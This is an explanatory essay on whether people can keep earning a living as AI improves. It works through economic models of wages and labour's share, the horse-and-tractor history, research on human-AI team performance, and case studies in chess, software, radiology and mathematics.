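The change took decades because the early machines were poor substitutes. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker promised that farmers would always need some horses for the light jobs. Tractors at the time were huge, and they could not work between rows of growing crops until the first general-purpose model came out in 1924. Even in 1940, more than half of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) concluded in *Reshaping the Landscape* that farmers had nevertheless switched much faster than people generally thought. So even if people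 and AI work side by side for a long time, that would not show that they always will.

Horses kept a comparative advantage even as tractors replaced them. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul a ton for 5 miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul a ton for 50 miles. Having the horse plough an acre saves the tractor a fifth of a day, in which it can haul a ton for 10 miles. If that hauling is worth less than the horse's upkeep for the day, the farmer will do better without the horse.

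Horse feed also became cheaper, with the price of hay falling by half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needs a stable and someone to look after it, and Smith points out that urban land and people's time had become too valuable to spend on horses. The person in the example had the same problem with her rent.

Few of these horses were sent to slaughter, at least at first. Federally inspected slaughterhouses took only about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. Many farmers kept their old animals until they died and did not replace them. Nobody breeds people for their labour, so if human wages fell below the cost of living, there would be just as many people, and they would need another source of income.

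### Are people different from horses?

Four differences might protect people. They can learn new work, they are the customers, they own property, and they vote. The first two are mainly economic, and the other two depend on laws and governments.

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that farmers still earn a good living, even though food has become cheap, because they, unlike horses, can drive tractors. He expects AI to lead to many inventions that make people more productive. He also argues that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others.

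Such unevenness can help. If the server in the example became ten times better at designs and no better at reports, each hour the person spent on reports would free it to draw ten designs instead of one, and her pay could then buy ten designs. But the server's advantage was already far greater in designs than in reports when her pay fell to 2 cents, so unevenness does not guarantee a living wage. Tabarrok accepts that the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises, and he says his argument is not a mathematical proof. The ability to learn protects people as long as they can find work that machines cannot soon learn as well.

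Unlike horses, people spend money, and they may choose to spend it on things that other people make. Albrecht asks where customers spend the money that AI saves them. As goods became cheaper in the past, Americans spent more on health care, education and restaurants, where more of each dollar goes to workers. He also cites experiments in which buyers valued an artwork more if others could not have it, by 44 percent for human-made art and 21 percent for art made by AI.

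To become obsolete in Albrecht's sense, people would have to have no part in making anything that anyone buys. He calculates that this is unlikely. Suppose that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and that people do 30 percent of the work in the rest. Labour would still receive

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent of all income. He calls this the lowest possible figure, but it depends entirely on the 15 and 30 percent that he assumed. If workers receive about 60 percent of income today, the economy would also have to grow about thirteenfold before their total pay was back where it started. And zero is the wrong test. Some horses still run in races and give rides to children, so by Albrecht's standard horses are not obsolete either.

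In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell agrees that people might always want some things because a person makes them, such as a live concert. Because machines can be mass-produced and people can't, even a mild preference of this kind could in principle keep most income flowing to workers. But he doubts that it will, because AI will also create new things to want, and an evening at a concert leaves less time for them. Albrecht reports that Trammell compares human-made goods to original Coca-Cola, which had half of the American soda market until rival drinks and the company's own new varieties reduced its share to less than 20 percent.

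Trammell's doubts seem reasonable, because past spending on services is weak evidence that customers want to be served by people. Albrecht himself writes that restaurants hire waiters to take orders and correct mistakes. People who spent more on restaurants as they grew richer may have wanted only the meal. Some people will certainly pay extra for a human musician or nurse, but it is much less certain that this demand could support everyone who now works in an office or a warehouse.

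A person who owns shares in AI companies, or the land under a data centre, can live well without a job. This is an enormous advantage over horses, which were property themselves. But income from property replaces wages, so it is no reason to expect that people will always have work. It also doesn't help people who own very little, and it lasts only while the law protects owners' property, including from AI systems, which Smith worries may one day own their own means of production.

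Voters can make governments tax the owners of AI or reserve energy and land for people. Smith expects voters to do this, because societies seldom let a few people own everything while the rest starve. But he notes that something close to this happened in late nineteenth-century India, where farmers grew crops for distant buyers during a famine that killed millions. Those who starved could not vote out the British officials who governed them. It is a separate question whether people would keep their property and political influence once nobody needed their labour.

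Comparative advantage proves that a person and a machine can both gain by dividing the work, if their opportunity costs differ and transaction costs are low enough. This is a good reason to reject the idea that people will have nothing useful to do as soon as machines are better at everything. But the gain can be as small as 2 cents an hour, and Ricardo's reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will be enough to live on.

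## What happens to wages if AI can do all work?

In the example of the person and the server, her pay could never exceed the cost of having the server write the same reports. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies that rule to all work in an economy. He is the Yale economist who, with Acemoglu, explained how new tasks kept people employed, and he has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025. He concludes that people would still earn wages after AI could do all their work, but that their share of total income would shrink towards zero.

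Wages and labour's share are easy to confuse. A real wage is what a worker's pay will buy. Labour's share is the fraction of a country's income that workers receive as pay, while the rest goes to the owners of machines, land and other property. If a baker's pay doubles while the country's income grows tenfold, he can buy twice as much bread, but his share of the country's income falls to a fifth of what it was.

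### Restrepo's model

Restrepo assumes that people develop AGI, by which he means knowing how to use computers to do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work through machines that the computers control. He also assumes that compute, though finite at any moment, keeps growing without limit.

People or machines can then do each kind of work:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α).

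Here α is the compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. If α is 10 for translation, 10 units of compute replace an hour of a translator's time. α was infinite for translation before anyone knew how to make a computer translate, and with AGI it is finite for all work.

Some work may seem to need a human. Restrepo treats the human touch as a high value of α, so that enough compute can make up for its absence. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and he doubts that the patient would insist on a person. In *Discussion*, a comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators want to watch people struggle and win. They add that this hardly affects his conclusions about growth, since output can keep rising as long as machines take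 over enough kinds of work.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing science and defending the country. The economy can grow indefinitely without more of what he calls supplementary work, which may include crafts, literature, hospitality and academic economics.

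In his model, machines eventually take on every bottleneck, though Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest that they should leave some of this work to people. Suppose that machines grew all the food and people made all the deliveries. With ten times as much compute, machines could grow ten times as much food, but the same people would still make the same number of deliveries, and most of the food would rot in warehouses. Using some of the compute for deliveries would be better. Supplementary work doesn't cause this problem, so people may keep some of it to themselves.

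### Why pay settles at the cost of compute

Once machines do some of every bottleneck, a translator who works for an hour frees 10 units of compute for something else. She therefore adds as much to output as 10 more units of compute would. If we count every worker in this way and leave supplementary work aside, output is

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute that would replace all its workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces.

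In economists' terms, output has become linear in compute and labour. Another unit of compute adds the same amount of output, A, however much compute there already is. This follows from Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Before AGI, more compute made workers more valuable, because only they could do some of the work. In the AGI economy, more compute adds to output without making workers more valuable.

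A worker's wage is then

W = A × c,

where c is the compute that would replace her. No employer will pay more than this, because renting the compute would be cheaper. If she earned less, another employer could profit by hiring her and using the compute she saves elsewhere, so competition pushes her pay up to W. She will choose whichever work saves the most compute, so c depends on the hardest thing for a computer that she can do. Workers who stay in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this limit, since otherwise companies would automate that work as well.

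Wages in this model settle at a fixed level and do not fall as compute becomes more abundant. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the person's pay fell to 2 cents an hour but still bought as many reports and designs as before. She could no longer afford a room, but that problem does not arise in Restrepo's basic model because it has no scarce land. Wages stay the same if computers become twice as efficient at everything, because c halves and A doubles. But if computers improve only at translation, c falls for translators while A hardly changes, so translators' wages fall.

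Labour's share behaves differently. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom could be replaced by 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5,000 worth of goods a year. Each worker then earns $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

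Nobody's pay changes, but nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

According to Restrepo, the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, and he cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. He puts a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If computers reached 10⁵⁴, eight billion people would receive less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income, even using the upper figure for the brain.

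The same figures suggest this could take a long time. Eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so compute would have to grow at least that much before it earned as much as people. But a brain may be a poor guide to the compute a job requires. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If software can do most jobs with far less compute than a brain uses, labour's share will fall sooner.

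Wages might even keep rising. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AGI does scientific research, and new discoveries make both workers and compute more productive. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and discoveries raise productivity by 10 percent, then by his equations output grows by about 30 percent a year and wages by about 10 percent. Workers would get richer faster than they ever have, but labour's share of income would still tend to zero.

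Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed". People would not be obsolete in the economic sense as long as their wages were enough to live on, even though the economy would hardly need them.

### Will compute keep growing?

Thompson and colleagues think that Restrepo assumes too readily that compute will keep growing. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms also have theoretical limits.

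If both kinds of progress slow down, each increase in computing power will cost proportionately more. Companies might then stop adding compute while people are still cheaper for much of the work. The economy in the example could stay in the first row of the table, with labour receiving half of all income. This is a good reason to doubt the date at which labour's share becomes tiny, but a weaker reason to doubt that the share will fall, because compute has grown about a millionfold since 1980.

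How suddenly workers lose out depends partly on what holds automation back. If companies know how to automate a task but compute is scarce, they do it gradually. Workers move to other tasks, and total wages keep rising, though pay for a particular skill may fall for a while. If compute is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, companies can automate a task all at once after a breakthrough. The people with the last skill that nobody can automate may earn a great deal, because everyone else's output depends on them, but they lose that premium as soon as someone works out how to replace them.

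### Are workers better off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If one percent of them moved to an island and worked exactly as people did before there were any computers, they would produce as much as such workers used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left, which is impossible if competitive markets already arrange work in the most productive way.

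The argument is about total wages, so some workers can still lose. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers might lose in the move from today's economy to full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not even be paid what their work was worth.

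Another model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), shows why the objection about the starting point is serious. It divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by complexity, for instance by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. Every task is necessary, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

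In one of their examples, an economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and a unit of either can do the same amount of an automated task. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, because what machines produce is plentiful, which makes the tasks that only people can do scarce and valuable. Total wages then fall by about 85 percent, starting when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks.

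Wages stop falling when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91 percent. The ten units of machinery then do those tasks, and the one unit of labour does the remaining eleventh. Every task gets the same amount of work, so labour is no longer scarcer than machinery, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of machinery. People can therefore lose most of their pay while there are still tasks that no machine can do.

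In this model, with technology otherwise unchanged, wages are the same when machines can do every task as when they can do none, and much higher when machines can do some tasks but not all. So even if Restrepo is right that AGI leaves workers no worse off than if there had never been any automation, workers today could still lose most of what they earn.

### Does human work have an upper limit?

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation can lower wages by leaving people fewer tasks of their own. Further saving and investment can raise them again, because more machinery makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit.

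If there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are, machines will at some point be able to do all of them, and wages will then collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh think there may be such a limit because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as machines do not take over those tasks too quickly. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to the values they use in their simulations. The growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

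| Yearly fall in the fraction of tasks only people can do | Output in the long run | Wages in the long run | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2% a year | +2% a year | Stays well above zero |
| 12% | +18% a year | +12% a year | Tends to zero |
| 20% | +18% a year | Collapse, then stagnate | Tends to zero |

In the middle row, wages double about every six years while labour's share disappears. (Korinek and Suh's text gives the share in this case as tending to one. This must be a slip, because wages that grow more slowly than output are a shrinking share of it.)

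They also simulated how wages would change over time. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large part of the work but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. This recovery after a collapse resembles Allen's account of Engels' pause.

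Korinek and Suh treat new kinds of work as new combinations of old tasks, so new jobs do not change their result. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, combines tasks such as deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all these tasks can do the new job as soon as it appears.

But a society might keep some jobs for people even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing under full automation. Whether people would want that many depends on the demand for human company and care. Slowing automation could also raise wages considerably, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

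### When land and minerals run short

Restrepo's argument that workers gain as a group fails if production also needs something that nobody can make more of. People on the island would need land and energy, and they would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem with rare earth minerals: if the minerals run short, doubling compute and labour no longer doubles output.

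Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or metal, to their model, with a tenth of all income going to its owners. With this change, wages in their simulation peak after about 10 years, even if some human tasks always remain. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than machinery. Each additional machine has less of the fixed resource to work with and earns less, so eventually people stop building more of them. Automation continues and outpaces the growth in machinery.

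Suppose that machines can do all work, and that the total amount of machinery and labour grows a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same. By Korinek and Suh's formula, a worker's wage halves and the rent of an acre rises about 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Someone who used to spend a tenth of her income on the land under her home and the fields that grow her food could no longer live on her wage.

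Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation, Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AGI could push wages below subsistence. Scarce land, for example, could make that happen.

Technology could ease the shortage. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and better methods could produce more food from each field. He also points out that in his model, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if wages fell. But that would help only people who own land or other scarce resources.

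### Who saves?

Somebody also has to pay for new machines and buildings. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and in Korinek and Suh's model a typical household owns the capital and saves out of all its income. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), assumes that people save out of their wages when young and live on those savings when old, and it reaches the gloomier result that output itself can fall.

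Suppose young workers earn $100 billion and save half of it. New machines then reduce their pay to $60 billion, so they save $30 billion instead of $50 billion. Because savings pay for buildings and tools, the next generation has fewer of them to work with, earns less, and saves less. Each generation may be poorer than the one before, even though its machines are more capable.

This can happen only if the people who gain from the machines spend most of their gains instead of investing them. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, the owners reinvested enough of their profits for wages to catch up eventually. The owners of AI would probably invest much of their gains too, so a lasting fall in output seems much less likely than a fall in wages.

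### If AI systems cannot work together

A company also needs someone to divide up the work, pass it on without losing information, and notice other people's mistakes. Economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh, with Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the largest economic changes will come when AI systems learn to do this with one another. Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute published the essay on 29 October 2026.

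Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a study that distinguishes competence, or skill at individual tasks, from coordination. The study tested 100 people in six subjects and found that skill in one did little to predict skill in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. Copies of an AI system, by contrast, may all fail in the same places, so a second copy often adds labour without adding a second point of view.

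In the stage that Imas and colleagues call "minimal AGI", AI does at least as well as the average person at every task. This is a weaker standard than Restrepo's, because experts and well-chosen teams still outperform AI. Companies stay roughly the same size and people keep their jobs, but pay falls for any skill that AI matches, since employers can rent as much of that skill as they like for the price of the compute. Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026) reports that, in an example with only a few workers, pay falls for both specialists and the people who coordinate them.

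Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. If he is right, steady employment is weak evidence that AI is not affecting workers.

AI might later outperform every expert but still coordinate badly. Companies would then still be limited in size, because managers can pay attention to only so much, information gets lost when work changes hands, and employees look after their own careers. If AI systems learned to coordinate better than people, that limit could disappear and the economy could change very quickly.

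The essay rests on a 108-page theoretical model, and its authors say they are not making a forecast. They also work for a company that sells AI. Their argument gives people who are good at running teams a reason to expect steady work for a while, though not necessarily steady pay. It gives no reason to think that AI will remain unable to coordinate work. In Restrepo's model, coordination is one more kind of work, and once AI can do it, the people who do it will earn no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them.

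The other models differ in their long-run results as follows.

| Model | Key assumption | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Compute grows without limit and nothing else is scarce | Settle at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker | Tends to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | Machines can eventually do every task | Collapse to what a machine earns | Tends to zero |
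| Korinek and Suh, unlimited complexity | Some tasks always remain, and capital grows fast enough | Rise forever | Stays above zero if automation is slow, otherwise tends to zero |
| Barnett | Land and other resources are fixed | Could fall below subsistence | Becomes very small |
| *Robots Are Us* | Young workers save out of their wages | Can fall, along with output | Falls |

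## Does a complex world keep a place for people?

Economic models of AI treat an hour of someone's work as worth a certain amount of compute. Many people who expect humans and machines to coexist think this ignores how varied real work is. A hospital needs hundreds of different skills, and it seems unlikely that machines will be best at every one of them. Someone who says this may have any of four claims in mind:

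- Human and machine intelligence differ in kind, so each makes up for the other's weaknesses.
- Complicated work has bottlenecks that only people can clear.
- People want some things from other people.
- Engineers can design AI to work with people instead of replacing them.

### Partners with different strengths

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed US government money into early computer networks, proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov argued in several essays that brains and computers are good at such different things that they would do better as partners than as rivals. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call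 a machine simply "smarter than humans". A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless for nearly everything else.

Kelly is right that intelligence is not a single dimension. But a machine only has to be better in the dimensions a job requires to take that job, and a different machine can take the next one. Licklider himself was willing to concede that machines alone would do the most important thinking in the distant future. He guessed that people and computers might work together for 15 years first, though he added that it could be 10 or 500.

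### What happened in chess

Chess players have tried this partnership for longer than almost anyone. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player may consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) explains that the engine was supposed to calculate tactics and catch blunders, while the player supplied judgement and long-term plans.

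In chess, teams of humans and machines did very well at first. Between 2005 and 2008 organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments, which people could enter alone, with a program, or as a "centaur", a human-machine team. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur team consistently took first place, although programs could already beat the best human players by then. The 2005 winners were two American amateurs who used three computers and were better at managing them than their grandmaster rivals were.

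Engines then became much stronger, and the human contribution changed. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's observation that players began by concentrating on strategy and ended up doing "quality control". Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence that ordinary chess skill came to matter less, and skill at choosing and tuning engines more. They also point out that when an engine is far better than its human partner, the partner has few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. Today a player who overrules a top engine nearly always makes a mistake.

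Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study why such an advantage disappears. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself and has a style very unlike a human's. When the two suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. A win counted as one point and a draw as half.

| Who chose the moves | Share of points won |
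|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A strong chess engine, as manager | Up to 50% |
| A manager trained to know which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| A manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

Two partners of about equal strength but different styles could therefore do much better together. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and raised the opponent's level. With a slightly stronger Leela, the team still did better than Leela alone, but with a much stronger one, neither the engine nor the trained manager could benefit from Maia.

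Only the manager that could simulate the rest of the game still benefited from the weaker partner. No real team has such a manager, because it has to know exactly how the opponent will reply. Its results show that the weaker partner still had the better move at a few critical moments, but the other managers couldn't tell which moments those were. Unlike Maia and Leela, real partners can discuss a position, so the simulation may underestimate human teams. It still explains how a person can have something to contribute and yet make the team worse by trying.

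Chess also has fixed rules that determine who wins. In most work, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and an engine's skill at chess doesn't qualify it to make that decision.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a team can succeed. In augmentation, a person with AI does better than the person alone. In synergy, the team also does better than the AI alone. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then

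synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A).

The coexistence argument depends on synergy, meaning that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. If the team does better than the person but worse than the machine, an employer who cares only about the result will leave the person out.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

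The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the team did 0.46 better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was equally accurate in both, and people were shown its advice in the same way.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
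| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who can barely tell a real review from a fake one can't tell good advice from bad either, so they overrule the AI when it is right. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied.

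Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, which chose between fixed options. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, released 26 October 2026) found much the same result for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Generative AI had offered some hope because teams did better at creating things than at making decisions. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the team did 0.35 worse than the better partner alone.

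The change from 0.23 to 0.35 is not evidence that teams are getting worse, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments and their margins of error overlap. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and its authors checked only about 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments must have used AI systems that are now out of date. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher makes the team look slightly worse than it is, since that partner's score is partly luck.

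Even so, *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) also describes real synergy as rare. This counts against the idea that different kinds of mind naturally complement each other. People and AI do think differently, but that helps only when somebody knows which of them to trust on which question. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews and fewer will resemble the birds.

One encouraging result of the 2026 analysis is that teams that split a task between people and AI did better than teams in which both worked on the whole task. The analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the difference, but the result is a reason to look at how the parts of a job fit together.

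### The O-ring

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, though nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that if a product needs many steps and one bad step ruins it, the quality of the steps multiplies instead of adding up.

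Suppose that preparing a legal contract takes ten steps, and that a lawyer gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The chance that the whole contract is sound is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

Now AI takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99.9 percent of the time. The lawyer keeps the tenth, and the chance becomes

0.999⁹ × 0.9 = 0.89.

Her skill at this one step now matters much more. If she improves at it from 90 to 95 percent, the chance of a sound contract rises by 5 percentage points. Without the AI, the same improvement would have added only 2 points, because one of the other steps would probably have gone wrong anyway. Clients should therefore be willing to pay more for a careful lawyer. She also has more time for the step, since she no longer does the other nine.

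In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this effect with a worker who divides her time among the tasks that machines leave. They conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, and that the usual indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI exaggerate the danger by adding up tasks as if each were separate.

But multiplication also makes it more profitable to replace her. Suppose a machine learns to do the tenth step correctly 99.9 percent of the time. If people still did the other nine steps, using the machine would raise the chance of a sound contract by about 4 points. If AI already did those nine, using it for the tenth would raise the chance by about 10 points. The last person in the process is therefore the most valuable, but the company also gains the most by replacing her. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, companies may also automate several tasks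 at once after machines have improved steadily for a long time, so a worker may get little warning.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks because programmers leave a record of almost everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effect of using all three generations of tools: programs that finish a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

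| What developers produced | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times, or 180% more |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 times, or 50% more |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times, or 30% more |

After code is written, somebody still has to check that the change works with the rest of the program, ask for corrections, and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at this next stage is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for less of the other.

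As an illustration, suppose that finished software depends equally on code and on human review. With this elasticity, economists would write

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3),

where code, review and output all start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and people do no more reviewing, output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent.

The new software has also found few users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the total use of new apps during the first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and developers who choose to adopt AI may differ from those who don't in ways the comparison missed.

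A second study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), avoids part of that problem by looking at whole companies. It uses records from 718 of them. After companies adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code, but the number of tasks and projects they finished did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. They also found no significant change in employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the companies' total workforce.

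UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after the agents arrived, a change took 49 percent longer to get from submission into the product. The time went into checking, as reviewers sent back nearly twice as large a share of changes and the share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14 percent. So AI created work for people where its own work fell short.

That work may not stay with people. AI already wrote 23 percent of the review comments in these companies, and the researchers interviewed in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* expect better AI to deal with the bottlenecks. A company that can write code almost for free but has to wait for reviewers has a strong incentive to buy a machine that reviews. The studies are good evidence that AI doesn't yet make programmers unnecessary, and they explain why, but they can't show how long the bottleneck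 will last.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55 percent more than when Hinton made his prediction. He has since said that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

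Radiologists do much more than read images. They decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with surgeons, take tissue samples with a needle, and answer in court for their mistakes. Most of the early AI programs each looked for one or two conditions, such as a bleed in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice anything abnormal. Programs also tended to do worse at hospitals whose machines and patients differed from those in their training data. Meanwhile doctors ordered more scans, partly because populations were ageing, so AI can't account for all of the extra work.

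Hinton mistook one task for the whole job. His mistake is the best-known case in which the bottleneck argument has been right so far, and a reason for caution about predicting the end of a profession from a test score. But having many tasks protects a worker only while machines can't do most of them. AI systems in 2016 had to learn each condition separately, while current ones can read a patient's notes, look at the scan and write the report.

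### Mathematicians and the computer

Until the 1960s, the American space agency NASA employed "computers", people such as Katherine Johnson who did calculations by hand. Machines then took over arithmetic completely, but NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists came to far outnumber its old human computers, according to Scientific American's 2018 opinion piece *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. Each improvement in computing made new problems worth attempting, and people had to work out how to attempt them.

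The coexistence argument is at its strongest here, because mathematics seems to have no end of problems. But the article also claims that people who work on the hardest ones "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult for computers. That doesn't follow, since a problem that is hard for every computer is usually hard for people too, and whether people are still needed depends on which of them gets further with it. The article also predicted that machines would be unable to run over rough terrain for the foreseeable future, and robots now do it.

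Proof itself was still a human job in 2018. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

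Mathematicians may now become the bottleneck. A mathematician who needed a month to read each manuscript properly would take 60 years to read all 722. But Lean can already do some of the checking. That leaves mathematicians to decide which questions are interesting, explain the answers, and teach, which is what universities already pay most of them to do.

When machines took over calculation, mathematicians moved to harder work that most of them liked better. It's not clear that they will have equally good work to move to this time. Choosing questions could occupy a few hundred leading mathematicians, but many others have built careers on proving what someone else thought worth proving. It is too early to know what will happen to their jobs.

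### Wanting a person

Chess engines have been better than people for over twenty years, and hardly anyone watches them play. Chess fans, like athletics fans, want to watch people, however good the machines become. Of the four claims, this is the only one that could still be true if AI were better than people at everything.

However, it protects some workers much more than others. Professional sport employs few people because fans want to see the best, and a single match can entertain a hundred million viewers. Recordings and broadcasts had the same effect on music. More people than ever play chess, but very few earn a living from tournaments. A nurse or a nursery teacher can look after only so many people at once, so care could provide far more jobs than performance.

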